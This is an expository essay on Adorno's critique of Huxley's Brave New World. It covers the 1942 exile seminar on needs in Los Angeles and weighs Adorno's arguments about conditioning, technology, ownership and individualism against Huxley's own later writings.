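# Adorno's "Aldous Huxley and Utopia": his critique of Brave New World

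## The novel, the exile seminar of 1942 and the essay

"Aldous Huxley and Utopia" is an essay by the German philosopher Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) about *Brave New World*, the novel in which the English writer Aldous Huxley imagined a planned, contented and unfree society. Adorno accepts much of the picture, but he objects that Huxley blames technology and plenty for how a particular economic order uses them, and so leaves the reader to choose between comfort without freedom and an older culture that came with misery. The essay grew out of a seminar that German-speaking refugees held in Los Angeles in 1942, and the questions they debated there shaped much of it.

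### The novel

Huxley wrote *Brave New World* in four months of 1931, while living in the south of France, and it came out in February 1932. He set out to parody the hopeful utopias of H. G. Wells. Britain was deep in the Depression, and Huxley was arguing that civilisation needed stability above all. Shortly before writing the novel, he had visited Sir Alfred Mond's advanced factory near Billingham in the north-east of England, which impressed him greatly. He gave Mond's name to the ruler who defends stability in the novel.

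The story opens in London in the year 632 After Ford, or AD 2540. The World State governs the planet under the motto "Community, Identity, Stability". Nobody in it has parents. Embryos grow in bottles at state hatcheries, where the staff sort them into five castes, from the Alphas, who manage, down to the Epsilons, who do menial work. The lower castes come in batches of up to ninety-six identical twins, and technicians stunt them before birth with alcohol and too little oxygen. The state also conditions people, shaping their reflexes, wishes and beliefs by controlling their surroundings. Conditioning starts in the bottle and continues with recordings played to sleeping children, which teach a Beta child, for example, to be glad of being a Beta because Alphas have to work so hard. Adults have steady jobs, games, shopping, films they can feel as well as see (the "feelies") and a duty to be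 promiscuous. For any distress that remains they take soma, a drug that soothes and cheers.

Adorno discusses four characters. Bernard Marx is an Alpha who specialises in sleep-teaching. He is too short for his caste and resents a society whose methods he understands rather well. Lenina Crowne works at the London hatchery, and is pretty, popular and content with nearly everything. They go on holiday to a reservation in New Mexico, where the old way of life goes on, and meet John, "the Savage". His mother, a World State woman, was pregnant with him when she got stranded there. The villagers never accepted him, and he has learned to express his feelings in words from his one volume of Shakespeare.

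Bernard takes mother and son back to London and enjoys the fame this brings him. Lenina wants John and offers herself in the way her upbringing has taught her. John, who adores her, turns on her in a rage. After his mother's death he tries to stop a distribution of soma to lower-caste workers, a riot breaks out, and the police bring him before Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe. Mond has read the Shakespeare he forbids to others. He explains that the State gave up high art in exchange for happiness and stability, and John replies by claiming "the right to be unhappy". Mond sends Bernard to an island. John withdraws to a lighthouse and whips himself as a penance, and sightseers arrive by helicopter to watch. When a young woman, probably Lenina, steps out, John attacks her with the whip, and the scene turns into an orgy that he joins. By the following evening he has hanged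 himself.

### The Institute in exile and the seminar on needs

The Nazis, who classed Adorno as a "half-Jew", took away his licence to teach in 1933, and he reached the United States in 1938. There he worked with the Institute for Social Research, which had found refuge at Columbia University in New York. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno* describes the Institute as a free-standing centre for Marxist scholarship that opened in 1923. Max Horkheimer had directed it since 1930. Its circle, which included the economist Friedrich Pollock and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, later became known as the Frankfurt School. According to New Left Review's *Introduction to ‘Theory of Needs’*, the group moved to Southern California in late 1941, mainly because of Horkheimer's heart trouble, and joined a colony of exiles that Thomas Mann called "German California".

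On 30 June 1942 at least eleven people met at the Adornos' home to prepare a series of seminars on the theory of needs. Adorno, Horkheimer, Marcuse and Pollock belonged to the Institute. The others included the playwright Bertolt Brecht, the composer Hanns Eisler, the writer and philosopher Günther Anders, the director Berthold Viertel, the journalist Rolf Nürnberg and Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science at UCLA whose training had little in common with the others'. Adorno's wife, Gretel, took the minutes.

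Pollock led the discussion. He had come to believe that capitalism had entered a new phase in which the state plans the economy, as under Hitler or Roosevelt's New Deal, and he asked whether such a system could end crises and satisfy the needs of the masses. The question had practical relevance because war spending had the American economy growing at nearly 20 per cent a year, and Vice-President Henry Wallace was talking of a pint of milk a day for every child. Pollock reasoned that crises come from three kinds of disproportion in the economy. He argued that the remedies of the nineteenth century had stopped working decades before, but that governments could now deal with all three by combining them with new ones. He also thought that the ruling class had a motive to do so, because it had come to see full employment as a condition of its own survival. He then put a political question to the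 seminar, asking how the subjugated classes would respond once hunger was gone and their standard of living kept rising.

Most participants doubted the premises. Horkheimer stressed the terror and injustice of class society. Adorno argued that the tendency to crisis lies in the accumulation of capital itself, which New Left Review judges to be the most left-wing position taken. He added that the group should study mass culture, since people's needs take shape there. Only Marcuse was alarmed by the possibility that capitalism could do socialism's work. He asked how anyone could stop that, and Pollock recorded the answer as "Don't know".

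*Brave New World* became the common reference because Huxley had in effect answered Pollock's last question. He had described a society that has abolished want and unemployment but kept its hierarchy, and in which the people at the bottom are grateful. Hingley (2021), in *Theodor Adorno and Anglophone Modernist Literature*, cites the translators Martin Shuster and Iain Macdonald, who name Wallace's milk and Huxley's picture of "frenzied material progress minus emancipation" as two themes for the discussions. Adorno's essay also reflects this context. He uses Pollock's concept when he describes the World State as "totally planned state capitalism".

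The session on the novel itself took place that August, again at the Adornos'. Brecht described it in his journal under 13 August, in an entry that appears in the notes to Anders, *Tesis para una teoría de las necesidades*, a Spanish edition of Anders's own seminar paper. Brecht was not impressed. He wrote that Huxley observes a decline in cultural needs: the more refrigerators people buy, the less Huxley they buy. He asked whether, if suffering created culture, an end to suffering would mean barbarism. He also mocked Pollock, saying that Marx could hardly have foreseen that the state would one day build roads. According to the source notes in *Prisms*, the book in which Adorno later collected the essay, Marcuse gave the talk on *Brave New World*, while Horkheimer and Adorno presented theses on need. The essay fits this account, since Adorno quotes Marcuse and Horkheimer at some length without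 citing a publication for either. Huxley had lived in the United States since 1937, but his name is on neither list of those present.

On 25 August Anders read his paper, which asked whether all needs for "higher" cultural values are artificial. The debate soon narrowed to the need for milk versus the need for gramophone records. Horkheimer held that demanding milk is immediately political, while demanding music is not. Reichenbach replied that a ruling class can secure its position just as well with milk as with culture. Adorno argued for milk, and he also attacked the idea of "saving" culture for a better society because it assumes guardians who decide to keep Bach and discard Schumann. Anders later compared the seminar to two chamber groups, Brecht's friends and the Frankfurt School, trying to form a small orchestra.

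### How the seminar paper became an essay

Adorno's contribution to the seminar survives separately as *Theses on Need* (1942), which begins from the claim that need is a social category. He reused passages from it in the Huxley essay, with their "more radical verdicts" trimmed, according to New Left Review. The essay first appeared in 1951 in the literary magazine *Die Neue Rundschau*, and Adorno reprinted it in 1955 in *Prismen*, a volume of essays in cultural criticism. Samuel and Shierry Weber's translation of the volume, *Prisms*, was published in London in 1967 and was the first of his German books to appear in English.

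Hingley dates the writing of the essay to 1942. It did originate then, but the text that people now read contains later material. Adorno discusses the foreword that Huxley wrote for an American edition in 1946, after the war, and the novel *Ape and Essence*, published in 1948. He also returns several times to the phrase *philosophia perennis*. Huxley's anthology *The Perennial Philosophy* dates from 1945, but this is weaker evidence because the phrase is much older. The English version gives the time since *Brave New World* appeared as "more than thirty years", which was not true before 1962, so that wording cannot date from 1951 or 1955. The translators worked in consultation with Adorno, who may have updated the figure for them, or the change may come from a later German printing.

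These dates affect how one reads particular lines. When Adorno writes of a "looming political catastrophe", he probably means the Cold War, because his next sentence is about *Ape and Essence*, which Huxley set after a nuclear war. A reader with 1942 in mind will think of Hitler instead.

### What Adorno had read of Huxley

Adorno knew much more of Huxley's work than *Brave New World*. In what remains of his library, Hingley found *Point Counter Point*, *Those Barren Leaves* and the story collection *Brief Candles*. An inscription shows that he gave *Point Counter Point* to Gretel in 1942, the year of the seminar. He also quotes from *Eyeless in Gaza* in a book on the philosopher Edmund Husserl. In November 1943 he told his parents that he was sending his father a Huxley book "from 1928", which he called "an outstanding extrapolation of the conditions in America". The editors of the letters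 think he meant *Brave New World* and got the year wrong. Hingley thinks it could have been *Point Counter Point*, which came out in 1928. The date supports her suggestion, but the description fits the dystopia far better than a novel about London intellectuals.

Several scholars have gone further and credited Huxley with a share in Adorno's best-known idea, the culture industry. Adorno and Horkheimer used the term for film, radio and other entertainment made and sold like factory goods. An ordinary example is a studio that tests an ending on a preview audience, changes it to suit the score cards and orders a sequel. They set out the idea in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they wrote in Los Angeles in the same years. Huxley had anticipated parts of it in a 1923 essay, "Pleasures", which complained of ready-made amusements that require no effort from the people who consume them. He also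 thought that such distraction kept people from noticing who ruled them.

David Garrett Izzo claims that Huxley influenced Adorno here. Hingley objects that Izzo's only evidence is the similarity between the two men's views. Angela Holzer, who used the letters to show how widely Adorno had read in Huxley, concedes that the extent of the influence is "quite difficult to gauge". The best single piece of evidence for it predates the seminar. Adorno's 1938 essay on the "fetish character" in music borrows Huxley's question of who is really being amused in a place of amusement, so Adorno had Huxley in mind when he was working out what is wrong with commercial entertainment. But the preface to *Dialectic of Enlightenment* lists Huxley among critics who defend culture as a value, which Adorno and Horkheimer say is not their concern. Their explanation of why entertainment is as it is, based on profit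 and the rhythm of industrial work, owes little to him. Huxley probably supplied observations and a question or two, while the theory came from other sources, mainly Marx.

### The refugee's panic

Adorno wrote for readers who knew Marx, and the essay's first pages rely on three terms that need explaining. *Reification* is the process by which human relations and people come to look and work like things. A job applicant who wonders what he would fetch on the market, and practises a smile to raise the price, is treating himself as an article for sale. *Commodity fetishism* is Marx's term for treating the value of goods as a property of the goods, when it comes from relations between people. If a pair of shoes costs as much as ten dinners, the price seems to belong to the shoes as the leather does, but it reflects who made them, on what terms, and how that work exchanges against the work of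 cooks and farmers. *Relations of production* is Marx's term for who owns and controls the means of producing things, and who works for whom. If a laundry buys a machine that halves the work, washerwomen who own the laundry can go home at noon, whereas an employer who owns it can use the same machine to dismiss half of them and keep the others until evening.

The essay begins with emigrants and turns to Huxley in its second paragraph. In the nineteenth century, Adorno writes, Europeans crossed the Atlantic to make their fortunes, and they adjusted eagerly because criticism would have hurt their prospects. The refugees of his own time "sought not to live better but to survive". In his account, they found a society with no gaps left in it, where an intellectual who wants work must give up being an independent person and become an employee of one enormous firm. Whoever refuses is exposed to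 the shocks that such a world inflicts on anything that does not make itself into a thing, and the intellectual reacts with panic. Adorno calls *Brave New World* a manifestation of this panic, "or rather, its rationalization", in which Huxley has turned the fear into a consistent system.

This does not hold as biography, because Huxley was not a refugee. He had toured the United States in 1926 as a successful author, came away partly dazzled and partly appalled by Los Angeles, and wrote the novel five years later in France. The excluded exile who cannot get a job unless he conforms is a portrait of Adorno and his friends. Adorno offers no evidence about Huxley's circumstances, and his argument does not strictly need any, because he uses the idea of panic to explain how someone can come to see a society clearly.

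Adorno draws here on Freud's *Group Psychology and the Analysis of the Ego*, which holds that panic breaks out when the ties that hold a group together dissolve and the energy bound up in them turns into raw anxiety. Adorno infers that a person in panic can sense what those ties consisted of, while people who still feel at one with the group cannot. The person in panic sees the advertising model's smile as "the contorted grin of the victim". He thinks that later events proved Huxley right, in small things such as aptitude tests that pick out the least intelligent boys to run elevators, and in the "rational utilization of corpses". In the novel, the crematoria recover phosphorus from the dead. Adorno does not name the real events he has in mind, but readers after 1945 would probably have thought of the Nazi death camps.

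## The conditioned society: a shared diagnosis and a dispute about its cause

In *Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932), the director of the London hatchery tells his students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do". The staff begin this conditioning before birth. They send embryos bound for the tropics through hot and cool tunnels and give them hard X-rays in the cool ones, so that the embryos develop a horror of cold. Later, teachers train them to love heat. Nurses let eight-month-old Deltas crawl towards roses and picture books, then set off sirens and electrify the floor. After two hundred such lessons, the children will hate books and flowers for life.

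An adult raised this way is telling the truth when he says he is happy, which makes Huxley's warning hard to answer. Protest begins with someone who wants something he does not have, and the World State has settled in advance what he will want. The system does not depend on cruel rulers either. Mond is clever and good-humoured, and sees himself as serving other people's happiness. In his 1946 foreword, Huxley wrote that a really efficient totalitarian state would rule over slaves "who do not have to be coerced, because they love their servitude". In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) argued that this kind of regime was more likely than the terror of George Orwell's *1984*, because punishment stops unwanted behaviour for a while and does lasting damage, whereas rewards make people want to do as their rulers wish.

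### What Adorno accepts

In *Aldous Huxley and Utopia* Adorno accepts nearly all of this as a description. He praises Huxley for never consoling himself that things are not so bad, and for refusing to believe that progress will correct the excesses of technical civilisation by itself. He also approves of Huxley's rejecting the comforting belief, popular among his fellow exiles, that the frightening side of America was only a sign of its youth. In the novel the golf courses of Mombasa, London and the North Pole are much the same. Adorno takes this to mean that America is ahead of Europe and that Europe is hurrying after it.

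Adorno reads the three words of the World State's motto as a replacement for the French Revolution's liberty, equality and fraternity. Community means that each person is entirely at the service of the whole, and that nobody can any longer ask what the whole is for. Identity means removing individual differences, down to the body. The hatchery director's voice trembles with enthusiasm when he speaks of ninety-six identical twins working ninety-six identical machines. Stability means that society stops changing. Adorno thinks Huxley extrapolated this static society from a real development, the weakening play of economic forces in late capitalism, which had also been Pollock's starting point in the seminar.

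Conditioning keeps the World State's social order in place. The term comes from behaviourist psychology, and Adorno notes that Americans were already using it for air conditioning. He compares its effect with that of the Protestant ethic, the religious sense of duty that drove earlier generations to work. A Puritan shopkeeper who got up at five still knew he would rather have stayed in bed, whereas people in the World State "resign themselves to loving what they have to do" without noticing their resignation. For social theory, Adorno concludes that it used to make sense to ask how society influences a person from outside, through the family for instance, because the person could resist. The children of the hatchery are formed entirely by society's suggestions, so no independent part of them is left to resist.

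The society in the novel also conditions how people respond to death. Staff give children sweets in front of dying people, so the children learn to associate death with sweets. When a crowd of these children swarms around his mother's deathbed, John is horrified, and they have no idea why. Grieving someone means seeing them as irreplaceable, so a society that grows people in batches has good reason to train them not to grieve.

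Adorno's most original use of the novel concerns class. The lower an embryo's caste, the less oxygen the hatchery gives it. At seventy per cent of the normal supply the embryo becomes a dwarf, and below that an eyeless monster, useless for work. Adorno calls this an "artificial slum atmosphere". In the past, he argues, scarcity stunted the children of the poor without anyone planning it. Once there could be enough for everybody, the directors have to produce stupidity deliberately. To Adorno, this shows that class has lost whatever basis it had in nature or scarcity and lasts only because people maintain it. He believed this was already true in his own time, when classes survived through selection, co-option and administrative decisions about who got what.

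The people at the top are no freer in their minds. When a loudspeaker in the hatchery whispers "Silence", the director and his students rise onto tiptoe, and Huxley remarks that even Alphas have been well conditioned. Adorno compares them with the well-off citizen of his own day who announces that the real problem is spiritual, or who is proud of not understanding modern art. In a scene above the English Channel that especially strikes Adorno, Bernard wants to delay a flight in stormy weather to be alone with Lenina, and asks whether she understands. She says that she doesn't understand anything, "determined to preserve her incomprehension intact". Adorno sees a new taboo here. Lenina is able to understand Bernard, but she would have to admit that life could be different, which has become a kind of blasphemy.

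Speech decays for the same reason. If the system fixes in advance what everyone will think and do, people can only tell each other what they already know. The women of the novel, Adorno writes, talk only as consumers and exchange information they could find in any catalogue. In the changing-room scene, for example, Lenina's friend Fanny quarrels with her about her love life, gives up, and makes peace by admiring Lenina's contraceptive belt and deciding to buy one like it. Adorno adds that Huxley hardly needed to exaggerate.

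The society in *Brave New World* worships Henry Ford, whose name replaces the Lord's and whose Model T replaces the cross. For Adorno, this worship represents a society in which means have displaced ends. Huxley's account of country sports illustrates the point better than the example Adorno picks. The planners once taught the lower castes to love flowers so that they would travel to the country and use transport. But "a love of nature keeps no factories busy", so the planners now teach them to hate the country and love country sports, and ensure that every sport needs elaborate equipment. The state thus produces people with desires that keep the factories busy, although factories began as a way to supply people with goods.

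The citizens are never alone, yet they have no real ties. Fanny is shocked that Lenina has slept with nobody but Henry Foster for four months, because the authorities object to anything intense or long-drawn. A strong attachment would give two people something to put before the community. Adorno credits Huxley with seeing that complete collectivisation and complete isolation go together. He calls the citizens "mute monads", after the self-enclosed units of reality described by the philosopher Leibniz.

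Adorno knew that he was taking all this from a conservative. In *«Mirabile mondo nuovo!» Adorno e Horkheimer lettori di Huxley*, Piromalli (2026) points out that Adorno and Horkheimer thought conservative critics often saw the defects of mass society better than progressives did, because conservatives were more distant from it and less inclined to optimism. As she reads them, the two men wanted to keep Huxley's criticism but direct it at the domination that technology can serve rather than at technology itself.

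### Technology or the relations of production

Adorno holds that technology by its nature tends towards "the abolition of labour", since machines do work so that people need not. If people instead live like machine parts, the cause must lie in the relations of production, meaning who owns and commands the machines and for what purpose. He says Huxley blames the machine itself, following a tradition of "romantic philistinism". Yet he concedes that the correct insight is "implicit throughout the novel".

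Adorno's most concise charge is that Huxley "makes a fetish of the fetishism of commodities". In Huxley's world, the mistaking of human relations for properties of things has gone as far as it can, since people themselves are manufactured in standard grades. Adorno objects that Huxley repeats this mistake by taking the appearance for the final truth about them. Huxley treats the manufactured human being as a new fact of nature, when in Adorno's view he should have seen a relation between the manufacturers and the people they make, which other arrangements could end.

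Adorno also denies that a preoccupation with means is always a loss, since purposes can come out of experimenting with them. His example, in a footnote, is Robert Schumann, who wrote that in his youth he had cared about the piano, the means, and in his maturity only about music, the end. Adorno thinks the early works are better, and he credits Schumann's experimenting with the instrument.

Huxley had partly answered Adorno before the essay was published. In the 1946 foreword he says that his theme is not the advancement of science as such but its advancement "as it affects human individuals". He takes the triumphs of physics and engineering for granted and describes only applications of biology, physiology and psychology, because only these can change the quality of life itself. This is a strong reply, because Adorno's claim about the nature of technology fits a power loom, but nobody invented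 sleep-teaching or oxygen starvation to save labour. They are techniques for making one group of people do what another group wants. Adorno could answer that such techniques are domination in the form of equipment, which is what he means by relations of production. But then he can no longer say that technology as such tends towards freedom, only that some of it does. He knew the foreword, since he disputes its remarks on the Marquis de Sade, but he does not discuss this passage.

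The foreword also shows that Huxley's view of the cause was less crude than Adorno makes out. Huxley writes that rapid technical change in a mass-producing economy, among people who mostly own no property, leads to confusion and then to centralised power. He wants applied science to serve free individuals, and sketches a community that would use it that way. In 1958 he expanded on the economics, arguing that machinery becomes more expensive as it becomes more efficient, so small producers cannot afford it and go out of business, leaving a few large ones. He wrote that party officials controlled these large producers in the Soviet Union, and that the group the sociologist C. Wright Mills called the Power Elite controlled them in the United States.

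By then the two men agreed that concentrated economic power was doing the damage, but disagreed about whether technology or ownership came first. Huxley thought that costly machines concentrate ownership, so a change of owners would not help much, and he could point to Russia as evidence. Adorno thought that the pattern of ownership decides what people build and how they use it. He could accommodate the Russian example because he counted a fully planned economy with rulers and ruled as a form of capitalism, "state capitalism". But this makes it less clear what change in ownership would be enough.

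### The four-hour day in Ireland

A conversation that Adorno does not discuss offers the best test of this dispute. In chapter 16 of *Brave New World*, Mond tells John that the lower castes work seven and a half hours a day at light, childishly simple tasks. He says it would be technically easy to cut this to three or four hours. More than a century and a half earlier, the Controllers put the whole of Ireland on a four-hour day, which caused "unrest and a large increase in the consumption of *soma*". People took the drug to escape their extra three and a half hours of leisure. The Inventions Office therefore leaves thousands of plans for labour-saving processes unused. The state could also synthesise all its food, but it keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer.

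This strongly supports Adorno's view of the cause. Plans exist for machines that would free people from work, but the government keeps them locked away. Labour continues in the World State because its rulers have decided that it should. The insight that Adorno calls implicit is therefore closer to explicit, since Huxley gives it to Mond, one of those rulers. But the chapter supports an explanation by power more than one by profit. Adorno says that the profit motive persists in the World State and traces the harm to production for profit. The hatchery does pay salary bonuses, and the planners do force consumption for the sake of industry, but Mond defends the long working day on grounds of stability and the workers' contentment, and mentions no one who makes money from it.

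Mond also argues that people cannot cope with free time, but the Irish experiment is much weaker evidence for this than he thinks. Official sleep-teaching began in A.F. 214, so by the time of the experiment the state had been shaping its workers for around two and a half centuries. It gave leisure to people it had designed for work and found that they did not know what to do with it. It did not compare them with anyone else. Mond reports "unrest", but that is a ruler's word and may mean that some of the Irish had begun to think of things to ask for.

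The same weakness affects Mond's second experiment. In A.F. 473 the Controllers settled twenty-two thousand Alphas on Cyprus and left them to run it. The colonists schemed to get out of low-grade work, and within six years they were in a civil war that killed nineteen thousand of them. Mond concludes that society needs Epsilons. But these Alphas had been conditioned to expect Alpha work, and they fought over drudgery. The plans in the Inventions Office might have removed some of it.

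Mond voices the doubt about leisure in the novel, but the subject also occupied Huxley outside it. He published essays called "Work and Leisure" in 1925 and "The Problem of Leisure" in 1932, and Hingley cites a suggestion by the musicologist Richard Leppert that Adorno had one of them in mind when he borrowed Huxley's question about places of amusement. Adorno compares Huxley with the comfortable citizen who says that people are not ready for socialism because they would not know what to do with their time, and dismisses this as a platitude devoid of truth. He dismisses it too quickly, because the first people to enjoy a four-hour day in a freer society would have grown up in the old one, and in that respect they would resemble the Irish of the novel. Adorno expects needs to change once production changes, but he does not say what happens in the meantime.

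Another argument supports Huxley's position. Mond tells the students that the earth's population doubled to two thousand million after industrialization began, and that half of these people would starve within a hundred and fifty weeks if the machines stopped. Any society that depends on machinery, including a socialist one, needs reliable people to tend it. But this need does not explain the castes or the seven-and-a-half-hour day, because by Mond's own figures the machines could be kept running with about half the labour.

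### A history without conflict

Adorno also objects that Huxley imagines history as a single line. He finds in the novel no struggle between opposed forces, only one technological reason that unfolds until it has absorbed everything. He compares Huxley to a liberal follower of Jeremy Bentham who foresees the greatest happiness of the greatest number and is upset by it. Huxley accepts the liberal story of uninterrupted progress and differs only in disliking the outcome. Adorno thinks this mistake has political effects, because readers who believe the outcome is inevitable will conclude that nothing can be done and adjust to it, as the World State would want.

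As a statement about the plot, this is wrong. In the third chapter Huxley gives the World State a violent past. Scientists had worked out how to grow babies in bottles, but Christianity kept governments from using the method. Parliament banned sleep-teaching in the name of liberty, and democracies kept rejecting a caste system. The Nine Years' War, fought with anthrax bombs, and an economic collapse followed. The new rulers ordered everyone to consume a fixed amount each year, and people refused en masse. The rulers' forces machine-gunned eight hundred advocates of the simple life at Golders Green and gassed two thousand lovers of culture at the British Museum. The rulers decided only afterwards that force was no good and turned to conditioning.

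Adorno mentions none of this, although it would have supported his argument. The techniques were available for a long time but changed nothing until one side had won a political struggle, which is close to his own view of technology. His objection does hold for the period after that victory. By A.F. 632 no one remembers the resistance, and Huxley shows no disagreement among the ten Controllers.

Even this calm is doubtful. Adorno notes that all the main characters, Lenina included, show signs of being disturbed, and argues that the enormous pressure on everyone is inconsistent with a society at rest. A state that had finished shaping its people would not need riot police or a daily drug. Mond says it is lucky that the world has so many islands, since otherwise he would not know where to put all the people who have become too individual. Adorno concludes that the World State would break open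 from within, and that Huxley had the evidence for this but did not use it.

### Pictures of the future

These complaints rest on an objection to the whole genre. *Brave New World*, Adorno writes, shares the vanity of all fully worked-out utopias: "Things have developed differently and will continue to do so." He is criticizing the practice of deducing a complete future from one idea, such as total enlightenment, as if history followed from a concept. He is not criticizing the accuracy of Huxley's guesses. The idea may well turn into its opposite, but nobody can tell from the idea alone whether it will, or whether it will stop there. How people will change is even harder to calculate, so the satirist caricatures his contemporaries instead. The result is the present "seen through inverted binoculars", which gives readers the impression that people will always be as they are now.

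This is hard to reconcile with the essay's opening pages, where Adorno says that the decades since 1932 had amply verified the book. The two judgements are compatible only if *Brave New World* is a good account of tendencies in Huxley's own time and a bad account of where they must lead. Adorno probably thought so, but he credits Huxley's correct predictions before rejecting this kind of prediction altogether.

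In 1946 Huxley named the absence of nuclear fission as the one vast failure of foresight in *Brave New World*, and two years later he published *Ape and Essence*, in which the survivors of a nuclear war worship the devil. Adorno calls the later novel a hasty attempt to correct a mistake that had nothing to do with atomic physics. In his view, the mistake was to think of history as linear, and adding a nuclear war does not correct it. He also finds the devil cult improbable.

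Adorno's last objection is moral. He says it is pointless to lament what will become of people when hunger has disappeared, because hunger persists, and the civilisation that Huxley accuses of providing too much comfort is the one that keeps the world hungry. In his view, Huxley has shifted the guilt of the present onto generations not yet born. The objection has force against a novel written in the Depression, but the novel's World State has fed everybody, and one can warn against a bad use of plenty without denying that people are starving.

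By 1958 Huxley was writing about hunger at length. He said his prophecies were "coming true much sooner than I thought they would", and gave overpopulation as the main reason. In his account, population outgrows the food supply in poor countries, shortages lead to unrest, governments take on more power to deal with it, and dictatorship follows. This changes the novel's argument a good deal, because the loss of freedom now starts with scarcity. It also only partly answers Adorno's complaint, since Huxley explains hunger mainly by birth rates and a lack of capital, while Adorno would have asked who owned the land and the grain. But Huxley no longer seems resigned, because he says people can refuse to co-operate with the forces pushing them.

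Huxley's evidence that his prophecies were coming true consisted of tendencies: advertising, propaganda, large organisations, and the rewards the Soviet Union gave its scientists. He admitted that bottled babies and standardised heredity could be ruled out for practical purposes. Adorno had noticed many of the same tendencies, so the two disagreed less about whether society resembled the novel than about what could be inferred from the resemblance. Huxley inferred a timetable, calling it "a pretty safe bet" that within twenty years all the overpopulated and underdeveloped countries would be under totalitarian rule, probably Communist. He was wrong about India, which voted its government out of office in a free election in 1977 and was still a democracy when the twenty years were up.

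## The individual, the past and the charge of nostalgia

In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley begins his defence of the individual against mass organisation with biology. Huxley argues that sexual reproduction mixes the parents' genes in almost endless combinations, so every person is physically and mentally unique. A culture that tries to standardise people therefore "commits an outrage against man's biological nature". He also thinks that people are only moderately sociable, closer to wolves or elephants than to bees or ants, so rulers who try to turn a human society into a hive will get a despotism instead.

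Huxley sees an organisation as a machine for living together. It is neither alive nor conscious, so it is good only insofar as it does good to the people in it. He defends this view against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that the individual's own contribution shrinks towards zero as science explains more of human behaviour. By that reasoning, Huxley jokes, Elizabethan England wrote Shakespeare's plays. Individuals do take most of what they know from others, but each uses it in a unique way.

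Huxley thought that liberty had meaning only in a community of people who co-operate freely, so he was not defending the lone competitor. He argued that power follows property, and that a democracy should therefore spread property as widely as possible and break its large organisations into self-governing groups. In *Decentralization and Self Government*, a chapter of *Ends and Means* (1937), he took up a French economist's plan to divide even the largest industries into co-ordinated groups of thirty people at most, each working as a kind of subcontractor. Members of too small a group have too little experience to pool, while those in too large a group may sink into the stupidity of a crowd.

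Schools would support this with an "education for freedom". They would teach the facts of human diversity, the values of freedom, tolerance and charity, and the analysis of language, so that pupils could recognise propaganda. The American Institute for Propaganda Analysis prepared such lessons from 1937 until it closed in 1941. Huxley recalls that clergymen feared for church attendance, advertisers for brand loyalty, and the army for its drill sergeants' authority. He half agrees, writing that pupils should learn enough to reject sheer nonsense, but not so much that they reject everything the guardians of tradition tell them.

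Huxley's biological premise does not fully support his argument. In the novel, only the lower castes are identical twins. Each Alpha grows from his own egg and is genetically unique, but most Alphas still conform. Independent thought must therefore depend on something besides inherited difference, and Adorno's objection is about what that something is.

### Adorno's argument

Adorno says that Huxley treats humanity and reification as rigid opposites, with living people on one side and a world of things on the other. He traces this to the novel, which traditionally depicts a person in conflict with fixed conditions. In his view, humanity "includes reification as well as its opposite", because an impulse becomes real only by taking an outward form. Someone in love has to write a letter, give a ring or make a promise, all forms that countless people have used before. These forms may fit the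 feeling badly, but without them the feeling would go unexpressed.

Adorno writes that family, parents, the individual and his property are all products of reification, so the past that Huxley blesses is of the same kind as the future he curses. Adorno gives no examples, but a dowry, for instance, puts a price on a bride, and a father who can disinherit his son owes his authority to the estate. The independent individual also depended on property. A shopkeeper who owned his shop was free to quarrel with his neighbours, but as an owner he was replaceable, since anyone with the money could have bought the shop. This is what Adorno means when he says that the individual is both everything and nothing for Huxley.

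Adorno then claims that individualist society produced the World State, or the real tendencies behind it, and so cannot be the cure. He asserts this more than he shows it, but he has in mind the familiar Marxist history in which competition among independent owners ends in a few huge organisations, much as in Huxley's 1958 account. The two men differ over the remedy. If competition among small owners led to the giant firms, redistributing property, as Huxley proposes, may only restart the process. Huxley could answer that his groups would co-operate under laws meant to keep them small, but he admitted that power was becoming more concentrated despite decades of such proposals.

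Adorno concludes that "Man's choice is not between individualism and a totalitarian world-state." A reader who thinks those are the only options will defend individualism and, if Adorno's account of history is right, help to bring about the totalitarian state.

Adorno also turns one of the World State's slogans against Huxley. Its citizens learn that everyone belongs to everyone else, which Huxley sees as the end of the person. His 1946 foreword traces the idea to the Marquis de Sade, who wanted everyone to have sexual rights over everyone. Adorno replies that domination means that some people have others at their disposal. If everyone were at everyone's disposal, nobody could rule, and a person who lived only for others would at least have escaped the struggle to preserve himself. This is a good point about the World State, which applies its slogan to sex but would never let an Epsilon give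 orders to an Alpha. It is less convincing as a picture of freedom, because people at everyone's disposal could not refuse anyone.

### Lenina, the Savage and the bottle

Adorno's main example is the scene in which Lenina comes to John's rooms to seduce him. John tells her that on the reservation a man who wanted to marry had to bring the woman the skin of a mountain lion. She objects that there are no lions in England. He offers to sweep the floor for her, and she points out that they have vacuum cleaners. Once she realizes that he likes her, she takes off her clothes. He calls her a whore and hits her, and she locks herself in the bathroom, although Adorno writes that John runs away.

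Huxley seems to have meant the scene as a clash between real feeling and a manufactured manner, but Adorno reads it against Huxley's intention. He agrees that each of Lenina's gestures follows a convention, but argues that convention does violence to people only when it makes them act against what they feel. Lenina is at one with her conventions "down to her very core", so they do her no violence. Complete socialisation might therefore produce a new spontaneity, "a new humanity", and Adorno says that American civilisation shows many tendencies in that direction. He sees John as a stock figure of the English novel, the shy, bookish youth tied to his mother, and says that Oxford and Cambridge breed this type as reliably as the hatchery breeds Epsilons. He interprets John's outburst as a hypocrite's rage at what he forbids himself, and attributes it to repressed homosexuality.

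Nothing in the novel supports this diagnosis, and Huxley gives a better explanation for John's horror of sex. As a small boy, John saw the village women whip his mother for sleeping with their husbands, and he later tried to stab her lover. Huxley already knew where such a horror might come from and did not need Adorno to recommend Freud to him.

However, the novel supports the larger point about convention better than Adorno shows. John courts Lenina with lines from *The Tempest* and abuses her with lines from *Othello* and *King Lear*. He would like to bring her a lion skin, which by custom a suitor gives in exchange for a bride. His passion is sincere, but he expresses it in forms as conventional as Lenina's.

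Adorno's claim about Lenina is harder to accept, because it conflicts with the rest of his essay. A few pages earlier he treats a perfect fit between person and society as the horror of conditioning, but here he sees in it the promise of a new humanity. He might say that the fit would be harmless in a society without rulers, but Lenina does not live in one, and he himself counts her among the characters who show signs of disturbance.

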